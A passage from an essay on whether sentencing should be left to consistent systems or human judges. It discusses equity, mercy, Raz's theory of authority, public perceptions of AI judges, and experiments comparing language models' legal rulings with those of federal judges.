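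People agree much less about amounts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his colleagues call this a translation problem, because people have no rule for converting a sense of wrongness into dollars or years. Weldon Angelos's jurors, for instance, agreed only that 55 years was too long. Robinson and Darley think a ranking can settle most sentences once a society has fixed its heaviest punishment, because the punishments for all other crimes have to fit below it in the right order. But the ranking can't determine what that heaviest punishment should be.

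Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman (2010) objected that the descriptions were too simple, because they specified exactly what the offender did and intended and so left little to argue about. In real cases people disagree about whether a woman consented, or whether a wife who killed a violent husband was defending herself, and their answers often follow their cultural values. Robinson and Kurzban had themselves found much less agreement about matters such as drugs and prostitution. Robinson replied that he had claimed wide agreement only about a core of violence, theft and deceit. That defence is reasonable, but it means people agree most where a guideline's ranking is least likely to be controversial.

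Agreement doesn't prove that people are right, either. As Singer says, a shared evolutionary history would give people shared intuitions whether or not those intuitions were true.

Brain scans have not settled this question. Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues (2008) scanned 16 people while they read 50 scenarios and rated the punishment for each from 0 to 9. An area at the front of the brain, which other studies had linked to reasoning, responded to whether the person in the scenario was responsible for his actions. Activity in areas linked to emotion, particularly the amygdala, rose with the punishment they chose. *Neuroscience and Institutional Choice in Federal Sentencing Law*, which summarizes the study, suggests that people assign punishment by intuition, with no check from reasoning.

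This study doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Worse crimes are more upsetting to read about, so the amygdala might respond to a mutilation even if the reader worked out the punishment coolly. The amygdala is also active in many tasks, so its activity doesn't show that a particular judgement was emotional. In 2015 Buckholtz and other colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the frontal area, and people then chose lighter punishments for the same crimes without rating the offenders any less blameworthy. This suggests the "reasoning" area does help to set punishments. Even a perfect map of the brain activity behind a judgement wouldn't show whether the judgement was correct, because brain activity produces both correct and incorrect judgements.

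### Telling a strong intuition from a weak one

A judge with a strong reaction to a sentence can at least check whether it is the kind that tends to mislead.

A person can test a feeling of injustice by seeing whether it survives reflection and more information. *The impact of algorithms on legitimacy in sentencing* (Tiarks, 2021) cites the criminologists Mike Hough and Julian Roberts, who found that people become less punitive as they learn more about a crime. In the 1980s, Roberts and Anthony Doob gave some Canadians a newspaper report of a sentence and others a summary based on court documents. The newspaper readers were much more likely to think the sentence too lenient. A feeling of injustice that depends on having read only a news report is weak evidence about the case.

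She can also ask who shares the feeling. If people with opposing politics or interests share it, their politics or interests are unlikely to be the cause. The objection to the crack cocaine ratio passed this test because former prosecutors shared it.

Then she can ask whether she would feel the same if the offender were of another race or looked different, or if the newspapers had ignored the case. This test isn't very reliable, because people often don't notice what influences them, as the dice experiments showed. It would be better to give a few colleagues the file with the name, photograph and press coverage removed.

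Finally, the judge can try to give a reason, although people are good at inventing reasons. Greene imagines a woman, Alice, who says she chooses men for their wit and kindness. Her friend notices that she has liked every man of at least six foot four and rejected all the others. Because height predicts Alice's choices so well, the friend can doubt her explanation without assessing the men's wit. Similarly, a judge who says she was lenient because a man showed remorse should be able to point to remorseful men she found unpleasant and treated just as leniently. If she has no reason yet, her feeling may still be right, but nobody else can check it.

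### Anger at the Hogg sentence

An appeal court later quashed Sean Hogg's conviction, so the question here is only whether unpaid work was a just sentence for the crime as people understood it in April 2023.

Some people would probably have been less angry if they had known more. STV's headline called Hogg a man, and readers who pictured an adult may have softened on learning that he had been 17. But the prosecutors had the whole file and still appealed against the sentence as unduly lenient. The critics also included a charity for rape victims and a Conservative politician, who don't always agree about criminal justice.

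Nobody tested whether people would have been as angry without the publicity. According to the barrister Thomas Ross, courts had long imprisoned rapists routinely, and most of those cases can't have been famous. But he was describing what courts do, which is not necessarily just, and perhaps few of those offenders were as young as Hogg.

The critics could give a good reason for their anger, since almost anyone would rank the rape of a child among the worst crimes, and courts send people to prison for much less. Lord Lake's reason for leniency was Hogg's age. So the anger was fairly good evidence that the sentence was out of line with those for lesser crimes, and that a court needed a strong justification for not imposing custody. It was poor evidence for any particular number of years, and no evidence that the guideline had forced the judge's decision. People could find out whether it had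 only by reading the guideline.

### Pity for an offender

Suppose a system recommends three years in prison for a young burglar, and the judge, watching him cry in the dock, feels the sentence is cruel. If the feeling is gone the next morning, or if she can't imagine feeling the same about a sullen man with the same record, it was probably a response to the burglar's tears. Bloom would add that the family he burgled may be just as upset at home, where she can't see them.

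Now suppose she feels the same pity, and the file shows that an older man had threatened to hurt the burglar's sister unless he broke in. She can then write down a reason for her pity. The threat would matter just as much if the burglar were sullen, and the prosecutor can challenge the evidence for it. She still can't tell from her pity whether the sentence should be two years or one.

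## What can a human judge add that a consistent system cannot?

The judge who pities the burglar because an older man threatened his sister can write that reason down. Somebody could then add "acted under threat" to the system's list of factors, and the system would apply it to every burglar who was threatened, including the sullen ones. So a human judge adds something lasting only if she does something a better-written system couldn't do as well. Philosophers and lawyers have suggested that she can correct a rule in a case nobody foresaw, show mercy, condemn the offender on the community's behalf, or answer for her decision.

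### Equity

Aristotle gave the classic argument for correcting rules in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but human affairs vary too much for any general statement to be right every time. When the lawmaker did not foresee a case, the judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have. Aristotle called this equity and considered it a better kind of justice, not an alternative to justice. He compared it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. In the *Rhetoric* he imagines a law against wounding people with iron. A man who hits somebody while wearing a ring has broken the letter of that law, even though its makers had weapons in mind.

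John Angus Smith offered an undercover officer a machine gun in exchange for two ounces of cocaine. The statute under which Weldon Angelos later received 55 years required 30 years for anyone who "uses" a machine gun in a drug crime, but Smith had used the gun as payment, not as a weapon. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this counted as use, partly because a gun makes a drug deal more dangerous even when it is only the payment. The justices disagreed even though both sides were trying to work out what Congress had meant. Equity requires each judge to guess what absent lawmakers would have said, so it doesn't remove the differences between judges.

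Aristotle's idea of equity also covers fewer overrides than judges might like. A judge who rejected the 100-to-1 crack-to-powder ratio for an ordinary street dealer was not exercising equity, because an ordinary street dealer was exactly the kind of offender Congress had in mind. She may have been right about the ratio, but she was disagreeing with Congress rather than handling a case it had failed to foresee.

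A defender of sentencing systems can reply that if a judge can state an exception, somebody can add it to the rule. Congress did this in 1994 when it let judges go below mandatory minimums for drug offenders who had little or no criminal record, used no violence or guns, caused no death or serious injury, did not lead others and told the authorities what they knew. This helped thousands of people, whereas a sympathetic judge can help only those in her own courtroom. The defender can add that an exception the judge can't state is hard to distinguish from favouritism.

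This reply is right that written exceptions leave new gaps, as Congress found after it rewrote the criminal-record test in 2018. The new version let in anyone who "does not have" three listed things, joined by "and", and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that having any one of them disqualified a person. But the new gaps are smaller than the ones they replace, and lawmakers can keep filling them.

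People can sometimes recognise an exception before they can put it into words, as the history of English law on battered women suggests. Kiranjit Ahluwalia killed her husband in 1989 after ten years of his violence, and a jury convicted her of murder, which carries a mandatory life sentence. The defence of provocation required a sudden loss of control, which fits a man who lashes out in a brawl better than a woman who waits until her attacker is asleep. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1992 because of new psychiatric evidence, but left the provocation rule mostly intact. Parliament dropped the requirement that the loss of control be sudden only in 2009. Many people saw that the rule treated women like Ahluwalia badly years before anyone had agreed on a better one.

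Human judges can notice cases that the next version of the rule should cover. Far fewer of these cases would come to light if nobody could override the system. Not every judge needs the final say, though, because a judge can also flag a case by recording an objection and referring it upwards.

### Facts that count both ways

The particularists who object to fixed weights think rules have a more basic problem than a few unforeseen cases, because the same fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known modern particularist, points out that pleasure usually makes an action better, but a torturer's pleasure makes it worse. Sentencing has plenty of facts like this. The guidelines in England and Wales treat being drunk as an aggravating factor, but being drunk makes an offender less to blame if somebody else spiked his drink.

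The obvious repair is to treat choosing to get drunk, rather than drunkenness itself, as the aggravating factor. A particularist will then produce a case where choosing to drink seems to reduce blame, perhaps an alcoholic who relapses on the day of his child's funeral, and the rule will need another clause. Particularists think the rule will always need more clauses, while their opponents think the clauses will soon cover nearly everything that matters. Neither side can prove its view just by giving more examples.

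Suppose a sentencing system uses 20 facts, each either present or absent. If every fact has one fixed weight, somebody has to choose 20 numbers. If any two facts can also affect each other's weight, there are 190 pairs to consider as well. If any combination of facts could need its own weight, there are 2²⁰, or slightly over a million. American federal courts sentence over 60,000 people a year, so most of these combinations would never appear in the records, and a program trained on past cases would have to assume that the missing combinations follow the same pattern as the recorded ones.

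A judge has seen even fewer combinations than the program has, but she knows why drink matters. If it makes a crime worse because the offender chose to become dangerous, she can see that a spiked drink is different, even if she has never had such a case. Neither a printed grid nor a formula fitted to a table of coded facts can do this. A large language model would very likely treat the spiked drink correctly too, because its training text is full of people explaining why things matter. Particularism is therefore a good argument against fixed weights, but a weaker one against automated sentencing in general.

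### Mercy

In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that judges who attend closely to particular people tend to be lenient. She draws on Aristotle and on the Roman philosopher Seneca, who thought a wise judge considers the pressures that lead people to do wrong and remembers his own faults. Nussbaum compares this with reading a novel. A reader who has followed a character from childhood may still condemn what he does, but she is less eager to see him suffer for it. Likewise, a judge who has heard a man's whole story can find him fully guilty and still give him a lighter sentence than the crime would allow.

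The finding that people become less punitive as they learn more about a crime offers her view some support. But an offender's life story can also reveal planning and cruelty, and the victim has a story too. Whether close attention leads to leniency probably depends a good deal on whose story the judge hears at length.

In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, the legal philosopher Jeffrie Murphy doubted that a judge should show mercy at all. He argued that if a judge shortens a sentence because the offender was less to blame than he first seemed, she is only giving him what he deserves, which is justice and needs no separate name. If she gives him less punishment than justice requires, she is failing to do her job. A creditor can forgive a debt because the money is his own, but a judge who lets an offender off is giving away something that belongs to everyone else.

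Suppose a man with two years to live commits a crime that normally gets two years, and a judge gives him six months. She may think the usual sentence would punish him more heavily than other people because it would take up the rest of his life. That is a point about justice, and a guideline can include it. The English guidelines already list serious illness as a mitigating factor. But if she accepts that two years would be perfectly just and gives him six months out of kindness, Murphy would ask what entitles her to do so.

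One answer is that desert sets a maximum, not a minimum. On this view, the state may punish a robber for up to five years but doesn't wrong anyone by stopping at three. Bronsther's idea that a wide range of sentences is "not undeserved" fits this view. This answer greatly weakens Murphy's dilemma, but it leaves a complaint about equality. If two robbers are alike in every relevant way and the judge is moved to mercy by only one of them, the other gets no more than he deserves but can reasonably ask why he was treated worse. The judge could avoid this by showing the same mercy to everyone in the same position, but she would then be following a rule that a computer could also follow.

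In a chapter of *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), edited by Jesper Ryberg and Julian Roberts, Netanel Dagan discusses whether a computer could show mercy. If mercy means a shorter sentence for reasons such as illness or having small children to look after, a program could deliver it, probably more consistently than judges do. If mercy has to come from concern for the offender, the program would be passing on the concern of whoever wrote the rule, because nobody has shown that the software feels any. The offender would spend the same number of months at home with his children whether a judge or a program shortened his sentence. With a program, he would miss only the experience of having another person relent, which may matter to him, but hardly as much as the months at home.

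The way judges have shown mercy is also a reason for caution. Judges in Virginia seem to have been more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same risk score, and *Heart Versus Head* found in experiments that judges favoured people they could sympathize with. If judges can be merciful without giving reasons, neither they nor anyone else may notice this favouritism.

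### Machines that follow the law

Experiments on language models provide some new evidence for this old argument. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal in which sympathy for the defendant had swayed federal judges, and the model followed precedent instead. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who designed the original experiment, had also given the case to law students, who decided much as the model later did.

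*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, reports that they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model mentioned the sympathetic facts but set them aside as legally irrelevant. A prompt to consider sympathy for the parties worked slightly better in Katz and Zamir's experiments, making the models less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

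Posner and Saran ran a second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), with GPT-5. It reused an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann on 61 federal judges, who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. Half of the problem was about legal doctrine. A court in Wyoming applies a strict rule and uses the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota applies a looser standard and uses the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which in this experiment was the state where both drivers lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law.

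| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Choosing between the two states at random would have scored about 50 per cent. So would a perfectly consistent program that always chose the state where the accident happened, because it would be right under the Wyoming rule but wrong under the South Dakota standard.

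In these studies, GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so only about half the time. Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness may be a strength, because a judge who will depart from a rule can avoid a bad result. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said that law students resemble the models and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

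The evidence doesn't settle which reading is right, but the car accident study gives little support to the one that flatters the judges. If they had been bending the law to help deserving people, the more sympathetic party should have won more often. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report on the study, notes that sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The judges may have preferred one state's law because it seemed fairer, which the design of the experiment can't rule out, or they may have been out of practice on a technical point that their clerks would normally look up. Sympathy did influence the judges in the war crimes study, but it was legally irrelevant to the appeal they were deciding. Posner's comparison with students also assumes that judges become wiser on the bench, when they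 may only learn that nobody will stop them from departing from the law.

A better test would include one sympathetic fact that bears on blame, such as a threat made against the defendant, and one that doesn't, such as the defendant's charm. If judges responded equally to both, their departures from the rules would look like favouritism.

Neither study was about sentencing, where the law leaves far more to the judge and where some sympathetic facts are supposed to count. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, came closer. They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, and had law professors and practising lawyers write three judgments for each. One was what the court had actually decided. Another applied the statute rigidly and ignored the circumstances, and the remaining one relied on grounds that the law didn't support. The researchers then gave 128 of the cases to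 a range of models, without the outcomes, and checked which of the three judgments each model's decision was closest to. Converted into numbers of cases, their results were:

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
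| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models mostly erred towards the rigid judgment, which fits the other studies, while the three models with freely available weights erred towards the unsupported one. But the commercial models made few errors. GPT-5.6 made only eight, and although seven were rigid, that is weak evidence that it tends towards rigid judgments.

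Tu and colleagues built a larger system around Qwen and gave it notes on what courts had done in comparable situations. When they removed the notes, the system's errors shifted towards the standard penalty. This suggests that a model can learn some of the sensitivity to circumstances that it lacks, which counts against the idea that only people can weigh them.

The high scores are suspicious, though, because GPT-5.6 produced exactly the court's sentence in 85 per cent of cases, and human judges who read the same file agree far less often. Many of the cases may have had an obvious outcome, or the model may have read about some of them in training, since the recordings were public. Ryberg's objection to using human judges as the standard also applies to the benchmark.

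Language models aren't always detached, either. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with different backgrounds and beliefs who heard an emotional speech from the defendant. Their verdicts depended on ideology and affinity with the defendant, and their first impressions were hard to change. The models may only have been playing their assigned roles, but a court still can't assume that a language model will be a formalist regardless of its instructions.

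Models also differ in which way they lean. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which researchers asked five systems whether someone should break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 3.9 per cent of cases. The experiment was about contracts, not crimes, but it shows that a court choosing between two very consistent systems may be choosing between two moral outlooks, perhaps without knowing it.

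In hard cases, even a single model may not answer consistently. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalysed another researcher's test of GPT-4.1 on five contested legal questions. Rewording the question changed the model's answer at most 3 per cent of the time for two of the questions, up to 9 per cent for another, and between 28 and 52 per cent for the last two. At the upper end, the answer is effectively a coin toss. A court could usefully put the same case to a model in 2,000 different ways and learn that its answer is unstable, which nobody can do with a judge. Posner said in his lecture that when a case is that close, he would rather have a person toss the coin than a language model, because people could then argue about the decision.

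### Who condemns the offender?

Posner's remark points to something that accuracy tests cannot measure. In *Justice by Algorithm* (2023), the philosopher Isaac Taylor imagines two judges whose sentences are equally good. Judge Judy thinks each case through for herself, while Judge Joe always follows the recommendations of a program called ProTRACTOR. Taylor thinks that something valuable is missing from Joe's courtroom.

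Taylor starts from Joel Feinberg, who argued that punishment differs from a mere penalty because it expresses condemnation. A prison sentence carries a stigma that a parking fine does not. By condemning a crime, a community distances itself from it and shows the victim that her rights count. The length of the sentence is part of the message because it shows the offender how wrong his action was. Taylor thinks the judge delivers much of this message at the sentencing hearing, when she explains why one crime deserves more punishment than another.

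On Taylor's account, Joe can't do so because the sentences aren't really his. People could blame Joe for choosing a bad program, but it would make no sense to ask him why one burglar got three years and another got two, since he never considered the question. If ProTRACTOR had a hidden racial bias, the biased sentences would not reflect Joe's values.

Taylor argues for what he calls meaningful public control, which means that people who act for the political community must be responsible for each sentence. They could be judges or the officials who design the program. He considers requiring judges to decide every sentence themselves, but worries that they would rubber-stamp the program's advice even if they were free to reject it. He thinks requiring only that some human be in control is too weak, because a private programmer has no standing to condemn anyone on the community's behalf. A private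 company could build the program only under strict public direction, and people would have to be able to understand why it recommends what it does.

Ryberg rejects most of this argument in a reply. He doubts that the hearing needs to condemn the offender, since the conviction has already done so and the punishment will too. He also notes that Taylor gives no evidence that a condemning hearing brings victims any extra benefit.

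Even if judges should express condemnation at the hearing, Ryberg thinks Joe can do so. Joe has just sat through the trial and may be disgusted by the crime. Many judges already impose sentences that don't come from their own reasoning. In some countries they give shoplifters a fixed fine, and American judges who hated the "three strikes" laws, which required very long terms for repeat offenders, applied them anyway. Ryberg finds it hard to believe that these judges failed to condemn anybody. Similarly, he thinks a president who apologizes to a mistreated minority is still apologizing if an algorithm calculates the compensation.

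The fixed fine is a good counterexample to the claim that a judge must reach the sentence by her own reasoning, but it doesn't count against requiring meaningful public control, because a parliament set the fine and can say why. The comparison with the president is less convincing. If one of the victims asked why she had been given less than her neighbour, and the president could only say that the software had produced that figure, she might well find the apology hollow. The need to answer such questions seems a better basis for Taylor's view than condemnation does. An offender facing three years in prison has an obvious interest in a reason he can dispute, whatever the judge feels about him.

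A published grid does rather well by Taylor's standard, because a public commission wrote it and its members can defend each number. A secret commercial score does badly. Software that learns its weights from past sentences falls in between, because public judges passed those sentences but nobody chose the weights.

### Whose reasons can people check?

Human judges seem to have an advantage here because they explain themselves, but there are good grounds to doubt that they are more transparent than algorithms. Chiao raises this doubt in *Transparency at Sentencing*, another chapter of the 2022 collection. The lawyers in the dice experiment had reasons from the file for their sentences and did not know that the dice had affected them. Judges rarely describe everything they considered, as Ryberg says in his reply to Taylor, and they may not know themselves how they arrived at four years rather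 than five.

Posner accepts that judges' published reasons can differ from their real ones. The University of Chicago Law School reports that he thinks this causes a further problem for language models, because they learn from the official version of how judges decide. Like a judge's, a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

An outsider may want to know what caused a sentence or whether the sentence can be justified, and different decision-makers are better at each.

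| Who decides | Can outsiders see how the number arose? | Can they change one fact and try again? | Who has to defend the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grid | Yes | Yes | The commission defends the rule, and the judge its application |
| Secret risk score | No | Only if the company allows it | Nobody, unless the judge gives reasons of her own |
| Language model | No | Yes, thousands of times | Nobody, unless a judge adopts its reasons |
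| Judge | Only through the reasons she gives | No | The judge, in open court and on appeal |

Machines that people can rerun are better for finding what caused a sentence. Hu and colleagues showed that a defendant's sex affected the models' sentences by changing it and running the models again. Researchers can do something similar with a large group of judges, as in the studies that gave every judge the same file, but a single defendant can't find out whether his sex affected his sentence by having his judge sentence him again as a woman.

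A judge's stated reasons are useful as justification even if they aren't what moved her. If she says that a burglar gets four years because he planned the crime and chose an elderly victim, an appeal court can check whether he did, and whether the law lets these facts count. She will also find it awkward to give only two years to the next burglar who plans his crime carefully. A computer could print the same reasons, and a court could check them in the same way, but they would not constrain the program's later sentences unless its makers had designed it to keep track of them.

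Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that accuracy could never make up for this. Even if an AI system could predict exactly how a good judge would decide, its answer would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, which are not reasons for sending anyone to prison. This is a serious objection to using a prediction to justify a sentence, but less of an objection to using it as a check. If a program predicts that most judges would give two years and this judge has given five, the prediction doesn't show that she is wrong, but it is a good reason to ask her to explain her decision.

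### Do people think a machine judge is fair?

People mostly prefer a human judge. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2022) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants, who accepted that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster but trusted human judges more. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low for emotionally complicated cases, which probably include many serious criminal cases.

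Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia studied why people prefer human judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Ordinary people in their experiments also rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair. But the gap shrank if the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could understand, and some AI proceedings with these features were rated about as fair as human ones without them. The preference had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether the judge understood the person's point of view. If that is right, much of the resistance could fade as people came to think the machines were accurate, and the finding gives only limited support to the idea that people want condemnation or mercy from a fellow human being.

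The machine's task also matters. Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel (2023) asked people about using algorithms at four stages of a case, from collecting information to carrying out the decision. People generally thought it fairer to use algorithms to collect information than to use them at the later stages.

These studies used short descriptions of imaginary cases, and none of the participants was facing prison. A person's view of robot judges may change when a real judge is about to sentence him, or when the algorithm offers him a shorter term. People also differ in how much they trust human judges. Taylor mentions a suggestion by the writer Pamela McCorduck that members of disadvantaged groups might prefer to be judged by an impartial computer. A 2025 survey experiment by Anna Fine and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants in general thought judges more legitimate when they relied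 on their own expertise than when they relied on AI, but black participants tended to see the use of AI as fairer than white and Hispanic participants did.

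## Can it be right to follow a system while believing its verdict unjust?

A judge may check the file, sleep on it, and still believe the system's sentence is unjust. She then has to decide whether to impose it, which is a separate question from whether it is just. People often go along with rulings they disagree with, as a footballer does when he leaves the pitch after a red card he thinks he didn't deserve. A judge's position is harder because someone else serves the sentence.

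### How much an objection proves

Whether a judge should follow the system when she believes its sentence is unjust depends largely on how likely she is to be right. In an invented example, a system passes 1,000 sentences, 50 of them unjust. A judge who reads every file objects to 30 of the 50 unjust sentences and to 95 of the 950 just ones, so only 30 of her 125 objections, or 24%, are correct.

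That makes 125 objections, of which 30, or 24 per cent, are right. Only 5 per cent of all sentences are unjust, so her objection is real evidence of injustice. But she is still wrong about three times out of four when she objects, because just sentences far outnumber unjust ones.

If she overrides the system whenever she objects, she corrects 30 sentences and spoils 95. This does more good than harm only if correcting an unjust sentence does at least about 3.2 times as much good as spoiling a just one does harm (95 ÷ 30). This assumes she always replaces an unjust sentence with a just one. If she succeeds only half the time, and her other replacements are as bad as the original sentences, the figure doubles to about 6.3.

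Some people would accept three to one when the judge wants to shorten a sentence. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Someone who applied the same view to the length of sentences would favour a lenient override even at 24 per cent, and would be very reluctant to allow a harsh one.

The answer changes a great deal with the quality of the system and of the judge.

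| Case | Unjust sentences she objects to | Just sentences she objects to | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unjust sentences | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 24% |
| 300 unjust sentences, same judge | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 72% |
| 50 unjust sentences, but she objects to only 1% of just ones | 30 of 50 | 9.5 of 950 | 76% |

With 300 unjust sentences, the judge is as perceptive as before but the system is worse, so her objections are usually right. In the last row, the system is good and she rarely objects without cause. In both cases, overriding the system does more good than harm, even if correcting an unjust sentence does less than half as much good as spoiling a just one does harm.

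Nobody can fill in this table for a real court, because that would require knowing which sentences were unjust. But a judge can ask what her objection rests on. If it rests on a fact the system was not given, such as the threat that made the young burglar break in, the system's good record is weak evidence that the sentence is just, since that record comes mostly from cases in which nobody was threatened. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 offenders acted under threat, and that the system, which had no information about the threats, gave 15 of them unjust sentences. Each of those 20 sentences has a 75 per cent chance of being unjust before the judge's own view is taken into account. If she objects to one, and is as perceptive as in the first row, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

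An objection based on the burglar's youth is much weaker if the system already reduces sentences for youth, because the judge may be counting it twice.

### Raz on authority

So far the system's record has given the judge a reason to doubt herself. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the stronger claim that an authority's decision can replace a person's own judgement. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to somebody else's.

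Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle where their boundary runs. She should decide by the reasons that already apply to them, such as what the deeds say. The neighbours ought to follow her decision if doing so would serve those reasons better than trying to work it out themselves. Raz called this the normal justification thesis. *The Service Conception* compares being guided by an authority with not being guided by it, so the comparison covers all the cases the authority decides, not just the one it gets wrong.

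Once the arbitrator has ruled, her ruling pre-empts the neighbours' own weighing of the reasons. Either neighbour may still think she got it wrong, but he shouldn't treat her ruling as one more consideration alongside the deeds and decide the matter again. Raz wrote, in a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, "The decision is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends."

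Raz argues that a ruling should replace the reasons it is based on. When an arbitrator settles a boundary dispute between neighbours, she has already taken the property deeds into account, so a neighbour who weighs the deeds again alongside her ruling counts them twice. If he follows the ruling only when it matches his own judgement of the deeds, he is exactly as accurate as he would be without her. Similarly, if a guideline sets five years for a burglary, that sentence already reflects the harm done, and a judge who weighs the harm again counts it twice.

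Replacing the judge's own view with the system's ruling still seems wasteful, because the judge may know something useful. Suppose the imaginary system always sentences two years too harshly, while the judges are right on average but vary as much as those in the 1981 survey. Each judge could then blend the system's figure with her own.

| Weight she gives her own figure | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
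| None | 4.0 |
| A quarter | 3.0 |
| Half | 3.9 |
| Two thirds | 5.6 |
| All | 11.6 |

Compared with simply following the system, a judge does better if she gives her own view a quarter of the weight, and worse if she trusts herself twice as much as the system. Pre-emption may therefore be the best policy for a judge who overrates herself, but not for one who knows how reliable she is.

In *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, Gur (2018) draws on psychology to argue that people overrate themselves. They judge their own abilities and interests too favourably, give too much weight to vivid examples, and think these biases affect other people more than themselves. If people treated the law as only one more reason to weigh, they would weigh it badly in the very situations it exists to deal with. Gur is writing mainly about ordinary citizens, and judges have less personal stake in a case.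 But the dice experiment and the bail studies give little reason to think judges are much better at knowing when to trust themselves.

### Does a sentencing system qualify?

Raz's test is hard to apply to sentencing. It requires that a person who follows an authority be able to form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani argues in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that this condition is a serious difficulty for Raz's account. A judge can't compare her sentences with the correct ones, because nobody knows what the correct sentences are.

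Judges as a group would have a lower squared error if they followed a system that reproduced their own average, whatever the correct sentences are. But Raz's test applies to each person separately. A judge whose colleagues are all too harsh, and who knows better, would do worse by following their average. However, a judge who is merely too lenient would also say that her colleagues are too harsh and that she knows better.

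Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, sees a deep tension in Raz's theory between justifying authority piecemeal in this way and asking people to defer to it. The piecemeal approach would at least let a court treat a sentencing system as an authority on some questions only. A well-tested risk score might deserve deference on who will reoffend, but not on how much punishment someone deserves for stealing a lawnmower. Raz also thought that an authority should base its decisions on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. A legislature that sets a minimum sentence to win an election fails this condition.

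Greater accuracy may not be enough to give a system authority, an objection Himma raises. A stranger who is better with money than you are has no right to run your bank account. But a judge has accepted a public office, and a parliament or its commission can tell her how to use it even when she understands the case better. A company that sells sentencing software has no such authority until a public body grants it some.

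### Great mistakes and clear mistakes

Raz considered whether an authority's ruling still binds people when it is wrong. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he distinguished great mistakes from clear ones, using the example of a long sum. Suppose somebody adds up about thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number. The mistake is tiny, but anyone can see it at a glance. Another total could be wrong by several thousand, and nobody could tell without doing the whole sum again.

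Raz left open whether authorities bind people when they are clearly wrong. If they don't, authority can still be useful, because a person can spot a clear mistake without repeating the authority's reasoning. But authority would be useless if every great mistake, obvious or not, freed people from it, since they would have to repeat the reasoning behind every decision to find out whether to accept it.

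A sentence can be a clear mistake or a great one. The dealer whose sentencing range for LSD depended on the weight of a sugar cube suffered a clear mistake, and so did Weldon Angelos, whose 55 years for selling marijuana exceeded the guideline sentence for murder. We can see that something went wrong without deciding what either man deserved. A system that gives every robber four years too many makes a greater mistake than many clear ones, but that mistake is harder to notice because the sentences are consistent with each other. If a judge thinks a robber should get four years and the system gives five, there may be no mistake at all.

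A judge can easily confuse a strong feeling that a sentence is wrong with a clear mistake in it. She can tell them apart by asking how she would show a colleague that the sentence is wrong. If she can point to a double-counted conviction, a missing fact or a worse crime that received a shorter sentence, the mistake is clear. If she has to reweigh the harm, the blame and the record to reach a different number, she is repeating the work that, on Raz's account, the system was supposed to do for her.

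Gur thinks pre-emption fails despite this distinction. He argues that even good authorities will sometimes order something gravely and manifestly immoral, and that a decent person must then refuse. Nobody can list such cases in advance, so to recognise one she has to weigh the reasons against obeying, which a pre-emptive ruling is meant to stop her from doing. As a middle course, he proposes that people have reason to cultivate a settled disposition to obey reasonably just laws, strong enough to withstand ordinary temptation but not so strong that they would obey when the law requires a flagrant wrong.

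That describes a conscientious judge fairly well. She doesn't reconsider every guideline sentence, but she would notice if one required her to do something monstrous. It helps less with the many sentences that seem merely too long.

### A rule that gives way is no rule

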